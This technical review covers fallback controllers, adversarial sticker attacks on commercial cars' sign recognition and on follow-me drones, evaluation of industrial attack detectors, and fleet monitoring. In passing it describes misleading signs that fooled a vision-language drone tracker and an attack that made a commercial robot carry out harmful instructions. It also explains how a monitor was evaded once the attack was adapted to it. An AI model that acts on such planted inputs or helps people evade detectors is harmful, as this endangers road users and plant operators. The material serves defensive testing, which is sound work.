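Alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose a machine has two errors, p and q. At each step, controller A sets p to 2q and q to 0, while controller B sets q to 2p and p to 0. Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if the machine starts at p = 0 and q = 1 and alternates between them, starting with A, then A makes p = 2, B makes q = 4, A makes p = 8, and the error keeps doubling.

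The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means the threshold for returning control to the learned controller is stricter than the threshold for taking it away. The pendulum's fallback takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and keeps control until that value falls to 0.1, about a third of the way from balance to the boundary. Designers can also require the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time. Neither remedy improves the learned controller, so if it keeps making the same mistake, the machine may cycle between the two controllers indefinitely, safe but making no progress. The rover avoids this after a full stop because a human operator has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

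### The cost of conservative limits

A fallback that intervenes too often keeps the machine from doing its job. Bansal and colleagues placed an obstacle in the lane beside a car, where it posed no danger. The car completed all ten runs without the LiDAR safety layer but only one with it, because the layer could not tell which lane the obstacle was in and triggered an emergency stop.

They then let the safety layer use the learned controller's lane estimates, so that it only released the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane. The car completed seven of ten runs. They argue that this preserves the original guarantee because lane detection does not feed into obstacle detection. However, both outputs come from the same trained model, and one bad input could make it both miss an obstacle and misplace the lane. Bansal and colleagues accept that their guarantee does not cover faulty lane detection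 and describe the change as trading a little robustness for performance.

The safety layer can also send the planner the constraint that a command violates, so the planner can issue a new command before the fallback takes over. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs in which it had initially failed to detect an obstacle in its lane. In the other 10, the planner reacted too late and the car relied on the emergency stop.

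Jäger and colleagues used two fallback controllers, a slower one with a larger recoverable set and a faster one that returned to the path sooner. In simulation, this let the learned controller stray 0.44 m on average before a fallback took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each fallback alone. On the real robot, however, both failures at a look-ahead of 0.5 s occurred with the combined design, when it switched directly to the faster fallback.

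### Fallbacks that conflict

A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may endanger another. Suppose two cars drive at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the front car's fallback brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle. The rear car's fallback starts braking half a second later at 6 m/s². As calculated above, the rear car needs a gap of 34 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the front car at about 7 m/s even though both fallbacks worked as designed.

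If the front car limits its braking to 6 m/s², the car behind needs a gap of only 15 m. The front car then has to act 90 m from the obstacle instead of 71 m, so it intervenes earlier and more often. It also has to detect the car behind and estimate how hard that car can brake, which may be little more than a guess if a person is driving it.

Vehicles that communicate can check that their fallbacks are compatible. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* applies backup trajectories to groups of aircraft over cities. If the aircraft accept a new plan only when all their backup trajectories stay clear of one another, the last accepted plan remains valid when the radio link fails, so each aircraft still has a compatible fallback. This requires every aircraft to follow its backup closely and switch to it at the agreed time, and it requires enough free space for all the backups at once, which is harder to find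 as traffic grows.

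## Attacks on perception in the laboratory and on commercial vehicles

The fallback controllers in the previous section tolerate perception errors up to a stated bound, which engineers usually set from errors that occurred by chance. An attacker can search for an input that causes a larger error, so security testers need to know how reliably attackers can cause such errors.

### Adversarial inputs and how researchers score them

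An adversarial input is designed to make a model commit an error that a person would not. For road vehicles, researchers have mostly studied printed stickers and posters. A hiding attack stops a detector from finding a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign where people see none. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes this disagreement between people and machine in its definition, so a genuine stop sign does not count as an attack. Of the 121 people shown images in the study, only 21% saw a real sign in the fakes, compared with 90% for the genuine sign.

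Proofs of local robustness give little protection against sticker attacks, because they cover only small changes to each pixel and a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

The usual laboratory score is the attack success rate,

number of images in which the attack works / number of images tested

Researchers film a printed sign from various distances, run a detector on the video and average the attack's success rate over all the images. This rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has full access to the target model. In a transfer test, the attacker prepares the input on a different, publicly available model (the surrogate) and hopes that it also works on the target. Transfer tests are more realistic for commercial cars, whose makers do not publish their models.

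### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Earlier tests on commercial cars had covered one model each. The researchers chose the three attacks that had already transferred between academic models in physical tests (RP₂, SIB and FTE) and prepared each on two surrogate models. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limit signs and one recognises both, which gives five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates for each pairing, there are 30 combinations.

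The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in bright afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without stickers, the cars displayed every sign in every run.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Second car, stop sign | All other pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
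| RP₂ | 18.9% | 3 of 3 runs with one surrogate, 0 of 3 with the other | 0 of 24 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 3 runs with one surrogate, 0 of 3 with the other | 0 of 24 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Someone who used the published scores to decide which attack to defend against first would also have chosen the wrong one. RP₂ had a published success rate of less than 20%, but it hid the stop sign from the second car every time. FTE had the best score on academic models, and its original paper also reported success on an unidentified commercial car, but it failed in all 30 of its runs.

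Poor copies of the attacks are an unlikely explanation. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. Under the original conditions, two of the rebuilt attacks scored within 3 percentage points of the published white-box results, and the third scored 24 points higher.

However, three runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. With 95% confidence, no success in three runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The average of 6.67% is statistically more reliable, but it is a poor measure of the danger from a competent attacker, who would buy the car, find a sticker that works and use only that one. Two of the six stickers worked every time against the second car's stop sign recognition, and this result is more relevant to that danger than the average.

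Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars remember signs, so they showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 to 3 s, hid it for 20 to 60 s and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about 3 s at most, but these three kept it until they had passed the sign's position. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

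With such a memory, a hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. An appearing attack has to work only once. If there are m such moments, the attack works at moment i with probability fᵢ, and the moments are independent, then

probability of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

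Over ten moments in an approach, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign at all ten in only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of approaches. An attack that works just 10% of the time at each moment fakes a sign at least once in 65% of approaches, even though its per-image score is far lower.

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to rescore the three hiding attacks on academic detectors. The transfer columns are averages over six detectors.

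| Attack | White-box, per image | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per image | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

For appearing attacks, the correction raises the measured success rate instead of lowering it. The appearing version of SIB had a white-box score per image about a third of the hiding version's, but it succeeded in 87.6% of whole approaches in the white-box test and 64.2% in transfer. The correction also changes which research looks worthwhile. One refinement to an appearing attack raised its score per image from under 70% to over 80%, but the attack without it already succeeded in 98.2% of whole approaches.

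Memory cannot fully explain the results on real cars. The first car resisted all six stickers but showed no sign of memory, and two stickers hid the stop sign from the second car even though it has memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor and do not know why the second car was so vulnerable to those two stickers.

UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced in a press release that stickers can make signs undetectable to some cars and make non-existent signs appear to others. The release does not mention the 28 failures, and the team had not tried any fake signs on the cars. Wang said in the release that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected", a claim based on the calculations and on tests with academic models.

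### Where the independence assumption fails

Successive camera images are nearly identical, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, it works throughout an approach or not at all. The attack with 90% success at each moment then hides the sign in 90% of approaches instead of 35%, and the one with 10% success fakes a sign in 10% instead of 65%.

Success also varies with distance. In the white-box tests, FTE worked in 89% of images taken within 5 m of the sign but in only 3% of those taken between 15 and 20 m. The formulas allow for a different probability at each moment, but an average does not show this variation. An attack that always works at nine moments and never at the tenth has an average of 90% but never hides the sign. An attack that always works at one moment and never at the other nine has an average of 10% but always fakes a sign. Without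 the independence assumption, therefore, an average of 90% is compatible with hiding the sign in 0% to 90% of approaches, and an average of 10% with faking one in 10% to 100%.

The results on the second car are also hard to explain if the stickers were only moderately successful at each moment and their results at different moments were independent. A sticker that worked 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments would hide the sign in all three runs only about 4% of the time. The two successful stickers must either have worked almost perfectly at every moment or have had results that were strongly correlated between moments.

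The number of moments is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues calculate it as

m = d / (vt)

where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to store a detection. They know only that t is at most about 1 s, so they averaged their results over values from 0.05 to 1 s and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The choice matters a great deal. Over 30 m at 30 mph, an attack with 90% success at each moment hides the sign in 79% of approaches if t is 1 s, but in less than 1% if t is 0.05 s.

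Speed matters for the same reason. The real cars were tested at 5 mph, which gives a car with t = 1 s 13 chances to detect the sign over those 30 m and lowers the 79% figure to 24%. The slow tests may therefore have overstated how well cars with memory resist the stickers on the road, unless motion blur or vibration weakens the stickers at higher speeds.

### Later tests on cars and drones

An appearing attack has since worked on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports tests of fake signs on two production cars from leading brands, with ten passes for each arrangement. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of passes. The researchers cleared each car's memory between passes so that one success could not carry over to the next. The memory explanation predicts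 this high rate, but the result does not isolate the effect of memory, because the attack was also new and had already fooled an academic detector in almost every image.

The researchers counted an attack as successful when the sign appeared on the car's display, and did not measure whether the car slowed down. They tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where the car stopped for a fake stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for three older fakes, partly because it detected them too late.

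In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. A printed pattern carried by the person makes the drone's tracker underestimate the person's size in the image, so the drone moves closer. In white-box tests, with a researcher moving the drone by hand, the best patterns brought it within arm's length every time. The attack was less consistent on three consumer drones, each flown ten times. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away and came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which normally follow at about 2 m, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Xie and colleagues suspect that these two lighter drones lack a check on the tracker that the Mini 4 Pro has.

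The drone result is more relevant to the running example than the sign tests are, because the error feeds back into the distance the machine keeps. An attack that made the camera network overestimate every distance would, while it lasted, make the car follow too closely, just as an accidental overestimate would.

### Robots run by foundation models

Robots that use large language or vision-language models can be attacked through what they read and hear as well as through image errors. The Decoder describes an attack that places misleading signs in a robot's surroundings. It succeeded 95.5% of the time against CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones. In one case, a drone looking for a police car accepted a civilian car with a sign bearing the police department's name. A person would not take such a sign as proof that the car belonged to the police.

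In the review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 96 papers, up to June 2026, on the security and privacy of these robots. They found no shared benchmark that covers attacks, defences and privacy together. Most teams build their own tests and define their own measures of success, so the reviewers often had to replace numbers with labels such as "high" and "medium". They rated 20 of the 23 deliberate attacks on the models as highly effective, but each rating is based on the original paper's test conditions. The sign attacks also looked strong under the conditions their authors tested.

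Physical tests are scarce. Gong and colleagues report in their review that evaluations typically use simulation, recorded datasets or a narrow range of robots. Several recent studies include real robots, but it is unclear whether their results hold for robots with other bodies, sensors or controllers. The review also includes an attack that made a commercially sold robot carry out harmful instructions, so real machines are not immune.

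Tests of defences often check only the model's text. Gong and colleagues point out that a robot can refuse an instruction in words and still carry out the unsafe action, which such a test would count as a successful defence. They propose a common protocol that scores the same attack at four levels: the text reply, the plan, the simulated behaviour and the behaviour of a real robot. This would show at which level an attack fails. The sign tests could not show this because the researchers had no access to the cars' internal outputs.

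### What a security test should measure

A test meant to predict harm on the road has to measure what the vehicle does. In the running example, engineers could run the same braking scenario with and without the attack and compare the robustness value ρ, the smallest margin to the gap rule. An attack that fools the detector in half of all images but leaves ρ unchanged is much less urgent than one that works in 5% of images, all of them during the second when the lead car brakes.

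In another review titled *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how each error would have to pass through the vehicle's software to cause harm. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system that combines several sensors. This gap is serious because a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the LiDAR data. But combining sensors does not guarantee protection, since some attacks target both sensors or exploit how the software weighs them.

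Zhang and colleagues also found that vehicles react to many attacks only if they last for several images and appear close to the vehicle, both of which are hard to achieve. Tests on simplified research software can miss these difficulties. One published attack makes a parked car seem about to move, but Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, does not predict the motion of stationary objects and so would ignore the false signal. A missed stop sign causes a collision only if there is cross traffic. Testers therefore need to report how often the conditions for a successful attack arise, and whether an attacker can create them or has to wait for them.

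A defence needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about it. Xie and colleagues tested a published monitor that checks whether a tracked object's movements in the image look like a pedestrian's. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases under their original attack, but in only 2.8% after they adapted the attack to the monitor.

Testers also have to measure how a defence affects normal operation. In the study of fake signs, one defence cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. With another, the detector found 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of attacks still succeeded. Neither defence would be acceptable in a car. According to Gong and colleagues, few studies of robot defences report this trade-off explicitly.

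Finally, the test needs enough runs. After 30 failures in a row, the upper 95% confidence limit on an attack's success rate is about 10%, compared with 63% after three. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to run each of 14 signs three times. They estimate that 30 runs would take at least 10 hours, during which changing daylight would alter the test conditions. A practical compromise is to try many attacks a few times each, then repeat the most successful ones under several kinds of light and at road speed.

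### Secrecy and replication

Wang and colleagues name five car models and say that they tested four of them, but not which four. They agreed to this with the manufacturers when they reported the weaknesses. The later study of fake signs names no brands. Withholding this information is reasonable, because attackers who knew which car was vulnerable could try the stickers on it before the manufacturer had fixed the fault.

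But leaving the car model unnamed also means that no other laboratory can repeat the test on a car known to be the same. If a second team found that all six stickers failed on a stop sign, it could not tell whether it had a different model, whether an update had fixed the fault or whether the first result had depended on the lighting. Owners of the vulnerable model also cannot find out that their cars are affected. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, name their three drones, so anyone can buy the same products and check the crash rates.

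Replicating a test requires the car's name, its software version and the printed patterns used. The software version matters because manufacturers can change a car's perception software without changing the model year. The cause of a result is even harder to establish without access to the car's internals. Wang and colleagues found that the cars keep detected signs in memory, but could not determine how long a detection takes to store, which detector each car uses or why two stickers worked on one stop sign and nowhere else. They found no evidence in manuals or on websites that the tested brands combine the camera with other sources to recognize signs, but the brands may still do so.

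Independent testers could work under confidentiality, with access to the software version and the detector's internal outputs, and name the car model once a fix is available. Manufacturers would have to agree to this or regulators would have to require it. Until then, outsiders can show that a particular attack works on a particular car, but they have little basis for concluding that a car is secure.

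## Attack detectors for industrial plants: benchmark scores and field performance

In waterworks and chemical plants, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves. An attacker who breaks into the plant's control network can feed these controllers false readings, send commands in their place or alter their programs. Many controllers were designed before anyone expected them to be connected to the internet, and replacing them is expensive. Operators can instead add a detector that passively monitors the plant's data and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

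### How a detector flags an attack

Suppose a tank with a floor area of 1.5 m² takes in 2.5 m³ of water an hour and lets out 2 m³. Its level should rise by about 33 cm an hour. If the level sensor reports no change, a sensor has failed or somebody is falsifying a reading. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but a plant has dozens of sensors and actuators that affect one another. Developers therefore train a model on recordings of normal operation to predict each reading from recent ones.

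The difference between a reading and its prediction is called the residual. The detector combines the residuals into one score, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A common threshold is the score that 1% of normal readings exceed.

Such a detector flags unusual behaviour, which a worn pump can also cause. It can also miss an attack that keeps the residuals small. Suppose the model predicts the water level from the reading one minute earlier, and the alarm requires an error of more than 1 cm. An attacker who lowers the reported level by an extra 0.5 cm every minute never triggers the alarm, yet after an hour the reported level is 30 cm too low and the tank may overflow. Comparing the reported level with the flow readings would expose the attack, unless the attacker falsifies those too.

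### The SWaT and WADI recordings

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. *PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) describes the best known, SWaT (Secure Water Treatment). Researchers in Singapore recorded it on a six-stage testbed with real equipment for chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. It contains seven days of normal operation, then four days in which the researchers launched 36 attacks (some papers count 41). Each reading covers 51 sensors and actuators.

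WADI comes from a water distribution testbed that can receive treated water from SWaT. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), the dataset has 123 variables and covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with attacks. Attacks take up 12.1% of SWaT's test recording and 5.8% of WADI's.

The attacks vary greatly in length. One SWaT attack lasts ten hours and, at one reading per second, makes up about two thirds of the attack readings in the dataset. A detector's score on SWaT therefore depends heavily on that attack.

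### Precision, recall and point adjustment

Researchers usually report three numbers:

precision = flagged attack readings / all flagged readings

recall = flagged attack readings / all attack readings

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is close to 1 only if precision and recall are both high.

For years, most studies applied point adjustment before calculating these numbers. If the detector flags any reading during an attack, point adjustment counts every reading in that attack as flagged. This is partly justified, because an operator may need only one alarm to start investigating. However, one lucky flag in an attack of 1,000 readings counts as 1,000 correct detections, while a false alarm counts as only one error.

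If a recording of 100,000 readings contains 12 attacks of 1,000 readings each, a detector that flags 1% of readings at random will raise about 1,000 flags, about 120 of them during attacks. The chance that it misses a particular attack completely is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so under point adjustment it almost certainly counts as having detected all 12.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
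|---|---|---|
| Attack readings counted as flagged | 120 | 12,000 |
| False alarms | 880 | 880 |
| Precision | 12% | 93% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Real data give the same result. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kim, Choi and colleagues gave random scores to the readings and obtained an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, as good as the best published detectors. Without adjustment, F1 was 0.216 and 0.109. Even these values show no skill, because a detector can get them by flagging every reading, which gives 100% recall and precision equal to the share of readings under attack.

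### Scores since point adjustment

Researchers have since proposed several replacement measures. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them by checking how often a detector with no skill reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors. On the main benchmark, a single random attempt did so on at most 11% of recordings under any of the new measures. Lyu then kept only the best of 41 random attempts, much as a researcher might train a model many times and publish the best run. The share rose to 98% on a measure that rewards flags close in time to an anomaly, and from 4% to 60% on AUROC, the measure of ranking used earlier for driving monitors. On measures based on precision and recall, it rose only to between 6% and 14%.

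Lyu did not test SWaT, and each recording in the main benchmark contains only one anomaly, so chance can affect the scores more. Researchers testing industrial detectors should still report a single run or state how many they tried.

A detector's score depends as much on the test data as on the formula. Bommireddy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 on SWaT without point adjustment, but they assembled their own test set, in which 21% of the time windows contain an attack. A detector that flagged every window would score 0.34 on that set. They say their result is not directly comparable with the published scores they list beside it, which come from several incompatible protocols.

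### From one plant to another

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually direct comparison of SWaT and WADI. All five detectors tested scored lower on WADI. The best, which the paper introduces, fell from an F1 of 0.832 to 0.615, and the weakest fell from 0.651 to 0.395.

Part of the drop in F1 occurs because attacks are rarer in WADI, so the same false-alarm rate lowers precision more. If the best detector had kept its SWaT recall and false-alarm rate, its F1 on WADI would have been about 0.79. Most of the drop comes from recall, which fell from 77% to 51%. Kreso and colleagues point out that three of WADI's 15 attacks change the readings by less than the normal noise.

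A detection method can do well on one plant and poorly on another, even when its model is fitted to each testbed separately. Moving a trained detector to another plant without refitting it is harder still. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) examines small models that classify network traffic between industrial devices. Such models often score almost perfectly on the network they were trained on, but that performance did not carry over to two other datasets without retraining.

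Researchers are developing transfer methods that map data from different plants into a common representation. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that one such method detected unknown attacks better than competing methods in four transfer tasks. It also finds that performance depends on the choice of source plant, so an operator would need to know which plant's data are informative about its own plant.

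A high score may also come from how the dataset was assembled. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) found such a flaw in Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial network traffic. The problem can arise whenever researchers process normal and attack recordings separately and then join them. If empty fields are written differently in the two sets, for example, a model can learn to recognise the formatting instead of the attack. The paper suggests that many other intrusion datasets have the same flaw, but it does not audit them.

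### Attacks missing from the training data

Some detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks as well as from normal data. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested whether three such detectors could recognise attacks they had never seen. The study used traffic from a small gas pipeline testbed, with 35 types of attack in seven categories, and removed one category at a time from the training data.

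A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, detected 97.8% of packets that maliciously changed the controller's parameters. When Kus and colleagues left these packets out of training, it detected 2.2% of them. However, the random forest still detected practically all packets in another category that was absent from its training data.

Results on three attack types that replace the pressure reading with random values suggest why. Two send absurd values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the models caught these even without training on them. The third mostly sends plausible values such as 7.52, and the models largely missed it unless they had trained on it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose the plausible values.

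Detectors trained only on normal data, like most tested on SWaT, cannot memorise attacks in this way. Kus and colleagues note that these detectors generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. They also depend on the training data actually being normal.

### Contaminated training data

Training data can include attack readings labelled as normal if an operator misses an attack, a label covers the wrong hours or somebody merges the wrong files. An intruder with access to the plant's archive can also insert them. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used SWaT data to measure the effect on 11 detectors. They added attack readings labelled as normal, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the training data, and separately added noise to normal readings.

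| Detector | F1 with clean data | Largest drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reconstructs sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local density around each reading | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angles to neighbouring readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram of each variable | 0.771 | 0.007 |
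| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The detector that scored best on clean data fell to about 0.440 when less than an hour of attack readings made up 1% of its training data. The methods whose scores barely changed summarise the data as a whole, so a few bad readings have little influence. The fragile ones mostly compare a new reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data. If a few of those neighbours come from an attack, another reading from that attack looks normal.

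The experiment probably exaggerates this weakness. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided the readings at random, so an attack reading in the training data could come from the same attack as a test reading, only seconds apart. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a detector will miss a repeat of an attack in its training data than of whether it will miss a different one. But the researchers made detection easier by setting each alarm threshold with clean, labelled examples of attacks, which a plant may not have.

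### When the plant changes

Even clean training data become outdated as equipment wears and operators change settings. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, examined the residuals of five published detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, a testbed that combines boiler, turbine and water-treatment processes with simulated power generation. They scored all the residuals the same way and set each threshold so that 1% of normal training readings would exceed it.

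On SWaT, four of the five detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of the normal readings in the test period, which is too many false alarms for any control room. The fifth, GeCo, which derives an explicit model of the process from normal data, flagged 1.3%. The study does not identify what had changed in the plant.

Three of the four unusable detectors still ranked attacks well above normal readings, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.85. Such a detector can look good on a benchmark and fail in use because researchers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on the labelled test data, which hides the drift, while an operator has to choose it beforehand. For one of the three, a threshold that followed recent scores cut false alarms to 3.3% of normal readings and still caught 71% of attack readings. For another, the same approach still flagged 10.4% of normal readings and caught only 16%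 of attack readings.

Operators could also keep updating the detector's baseline for normal behaviour. Shi and colleagues recalculated it every hour from a 12-hour window of recent data, pausing while alarms were unusually frequent. This raised one detector's AUROC on WADI from 0.450, worse than chance, to 0.785, but lowered GeCo's on SWaT from 0.887 to 0.518. A likely reason for the drop is that SWaT's ten-hour attack can fill most of the window and be treated as normal, an effect that a patient attacker could exploit.

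Updating only the detectors whose scores had risen persistently gave a mean AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.759 for updating all of them and 0.751 for updating none. But the rule used the whole recording, which an operator would not have when deciding whether to update. It was also unreliable on short chemical batches, where detection improved on only 5 of the 17 recordings it selected. Persistently high scores can come from either a change in the plant or a long attack, and the rule cannot distinguish between them. An operator would need other evidence to do so, such as maintenance records or an independent measurement of the water.

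### From testbeds to working plants

The SWaT, WADI and HAI results all come from testbeds. In their comparison of test environments, Singh and colleagues write that a benchmark allows fair comparison of one narrow property, but neither a benchmark nor a testbed can establish by itself how a system will behave with other hardware, workloads and timing. Attacks on a testbed do have real physical effects, which many purely digital exercises lack.

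Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *SRLR*, give a first-hand account of the access that several state-owned plant operators allow security contractors. Regulations classify the controllers' code as confidential, so the operators are not allowed to show it even to the security companies they hire. Some of the code belongs to equipment suppliers, and the operators cannot read it themselves. The operators will usually let a contractor passively record the controllers' inputs and outputs, and they often provide a test facility that runs the same control logic as the plant.

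Zhou and colleagues designed their detector for these conditions. It searches for a formula that reproduces a controller's commands from its sensor readings, then raises an alarm when the commands stop following the formula. Engineers can read the violated formula, which helps them decide whether the alarm is real. The method assumes that the control logic fits a short formula and that the sensor readings have not been falsified, so it would complement a detector of falsified readings but could not replace one.

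In a third review titled *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, use 226 sources to compare research on AI security with the needs of critical infrastructure. The gaps they describe include three they call tempo, visibility and scope.

The tempo gap is the difference between how fast attacks proceed and how fast organisations can respond. Thapa and colleagues argue that the useful measure is the time from the start of an incident until operators contain it, including the time to check the alarm, interpret it and get approval to act. Kreso and colleagues' detector raised an alarm 43.5 s into one SWaT attack, compared with 88 s for a competing neural network. If staff then need ten minutes to respond, the faster detector shortens the total from about 11.5 to 10.7 minutes. Kreso and colleagues write that the earlier alarm prevents physical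 damage, but they used recorded data and measured only the detector's alarms.

The visibility gap is that researchers usually assume they can inspect the data, the model and its components, while operators depend on suppliers who do not allow this. The confidential controller code is one example. An operator who buys a trained detector may also be unable to find out which recordings the supplier used, and so unable to check them for contamination.

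Testbeds have clear boundaries that real infrastructure lacks. SWaT and WADI are physically connected, but researchers normally score detectors on each separately, so the results do not show whether a detector at one plant would detect problems arriving from the other. Thapa and colleagues found little evidence on failures that spread between systems, which only 23 of their sources addressed.

They add that organisations may lack the authority or trained staff to act on an AI system's output. Existing frameworks for AI and cybersecurity offer sound principles, such as monitoring and human oversight, but often give operators no procedure for isolating a suspect model or undoing an update while the plant keeps running.

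### AI-assisted attackers and fixed benchmarks

AI systems can help attackers research a target, write convincing phishing messages and adapt existing attack code. Thapa and colleagues found the strongest evidence for attacks in which AI assists people or carries out some of the steps. Attackers still needed to understand industrial protocols and the particular process to move from an office network to a plant's controllers, although AI reduced the effort. Their literature search ended in January 2026, so these findings do not cover the more capable models released since.

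When attackers can test attacks more easily, a benchmark score becomes a weaker guide to field performance. If a detector catches 90% of the possible types of attack, an attacker who picks one at random escapes detection 10% of the time. An attacker who can try 20 types on a copy of the detector has an 88% chance of finding at least one that it misses, if the misses are independent, and can then use that type every time. The benchmark score is 90% in both cases because the attacks in the dataset are the same.

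The attacker still has to find an attack that both harms the plant and escapes detection, and a copy of the detector trained on public data may behave differently from the one in the plant. Confidentiality therefore gives operators some protection, but it also prevents independent testing.

A fixed dataset remains useful for comparing detectors, but estimating protection against an adaptive attacker requires new attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. The drone monitor in the previous section hardly ever raised an alarm once the attackers had adapted to it. Thapa and colleagues also call for evaluation with an active adversary. A testbed such as SWaT is well suited to this because testers can launch new attacks without endangering a public water supply. The scores would depend on the testers' skill and tools, so a detector that passed in one year would need testing again as those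 tools improved.

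## Monitoring systems in service and checking that fixes work

A large fleet encounters more situations in a week than engineers could stage on a track in years. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation of the company. This experience improves safety only if engineers notice what goes wrong, correct it and check that the correction worked.

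### From a logged event to a confirmed fix

For the running example, the process might go as follows:

1. **Log.** The car records its images, estimated gap, speed, commands and monitor alarms.
2. **Select.** At ten 1 MB images a second, one camera produces 36 GB an hour, too much to upload from thousands of cars. The car therefore keeps recent data for a short time and saves a clip only when a trigger fires, such as braking harder than 4 m/s².
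3. **Detect a pattern.** Analysts group the clips and notice that many show late braking behind pale trailers.
4. **Find the cause.** They replay the clips and find that the camera network loses these trailers against a bright sky.
5. **Change the software.** They retrain the network with more images of pale trailers.
6. **Test.** They run the new version on the saved clips, on simulated variations and on all the older test scenarios, in case the retraining made something else worse.
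7. **Release.** They update a small part of the fleet first, because a new fault in shared software could affect every car at once.
8. **Confirm.** They compare how often late braking occurs per encounter with a pale trailer before and after the release.

After the tests in step 6, engineers still need data from the road, because only that data can show how often the fault still occurs there. A recorded clip does not respond to the new software's braking, and a simulation contains only the variations that somebody thought of.

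### Leading indicators

Crashes are too rare to reveal a fault quickly. Waymo's reported rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.3 a week at two million miles a week. If the same cars braked hard 100 times per million miles, that would be 200 times a week. A new release that made both events 20% more common would add 40 hard-braking events a week, well outside the chance variation of about 14. Seeing the same increase in injury crashes as clearly would require 200 crashes, which would take almost three years to accumulate.

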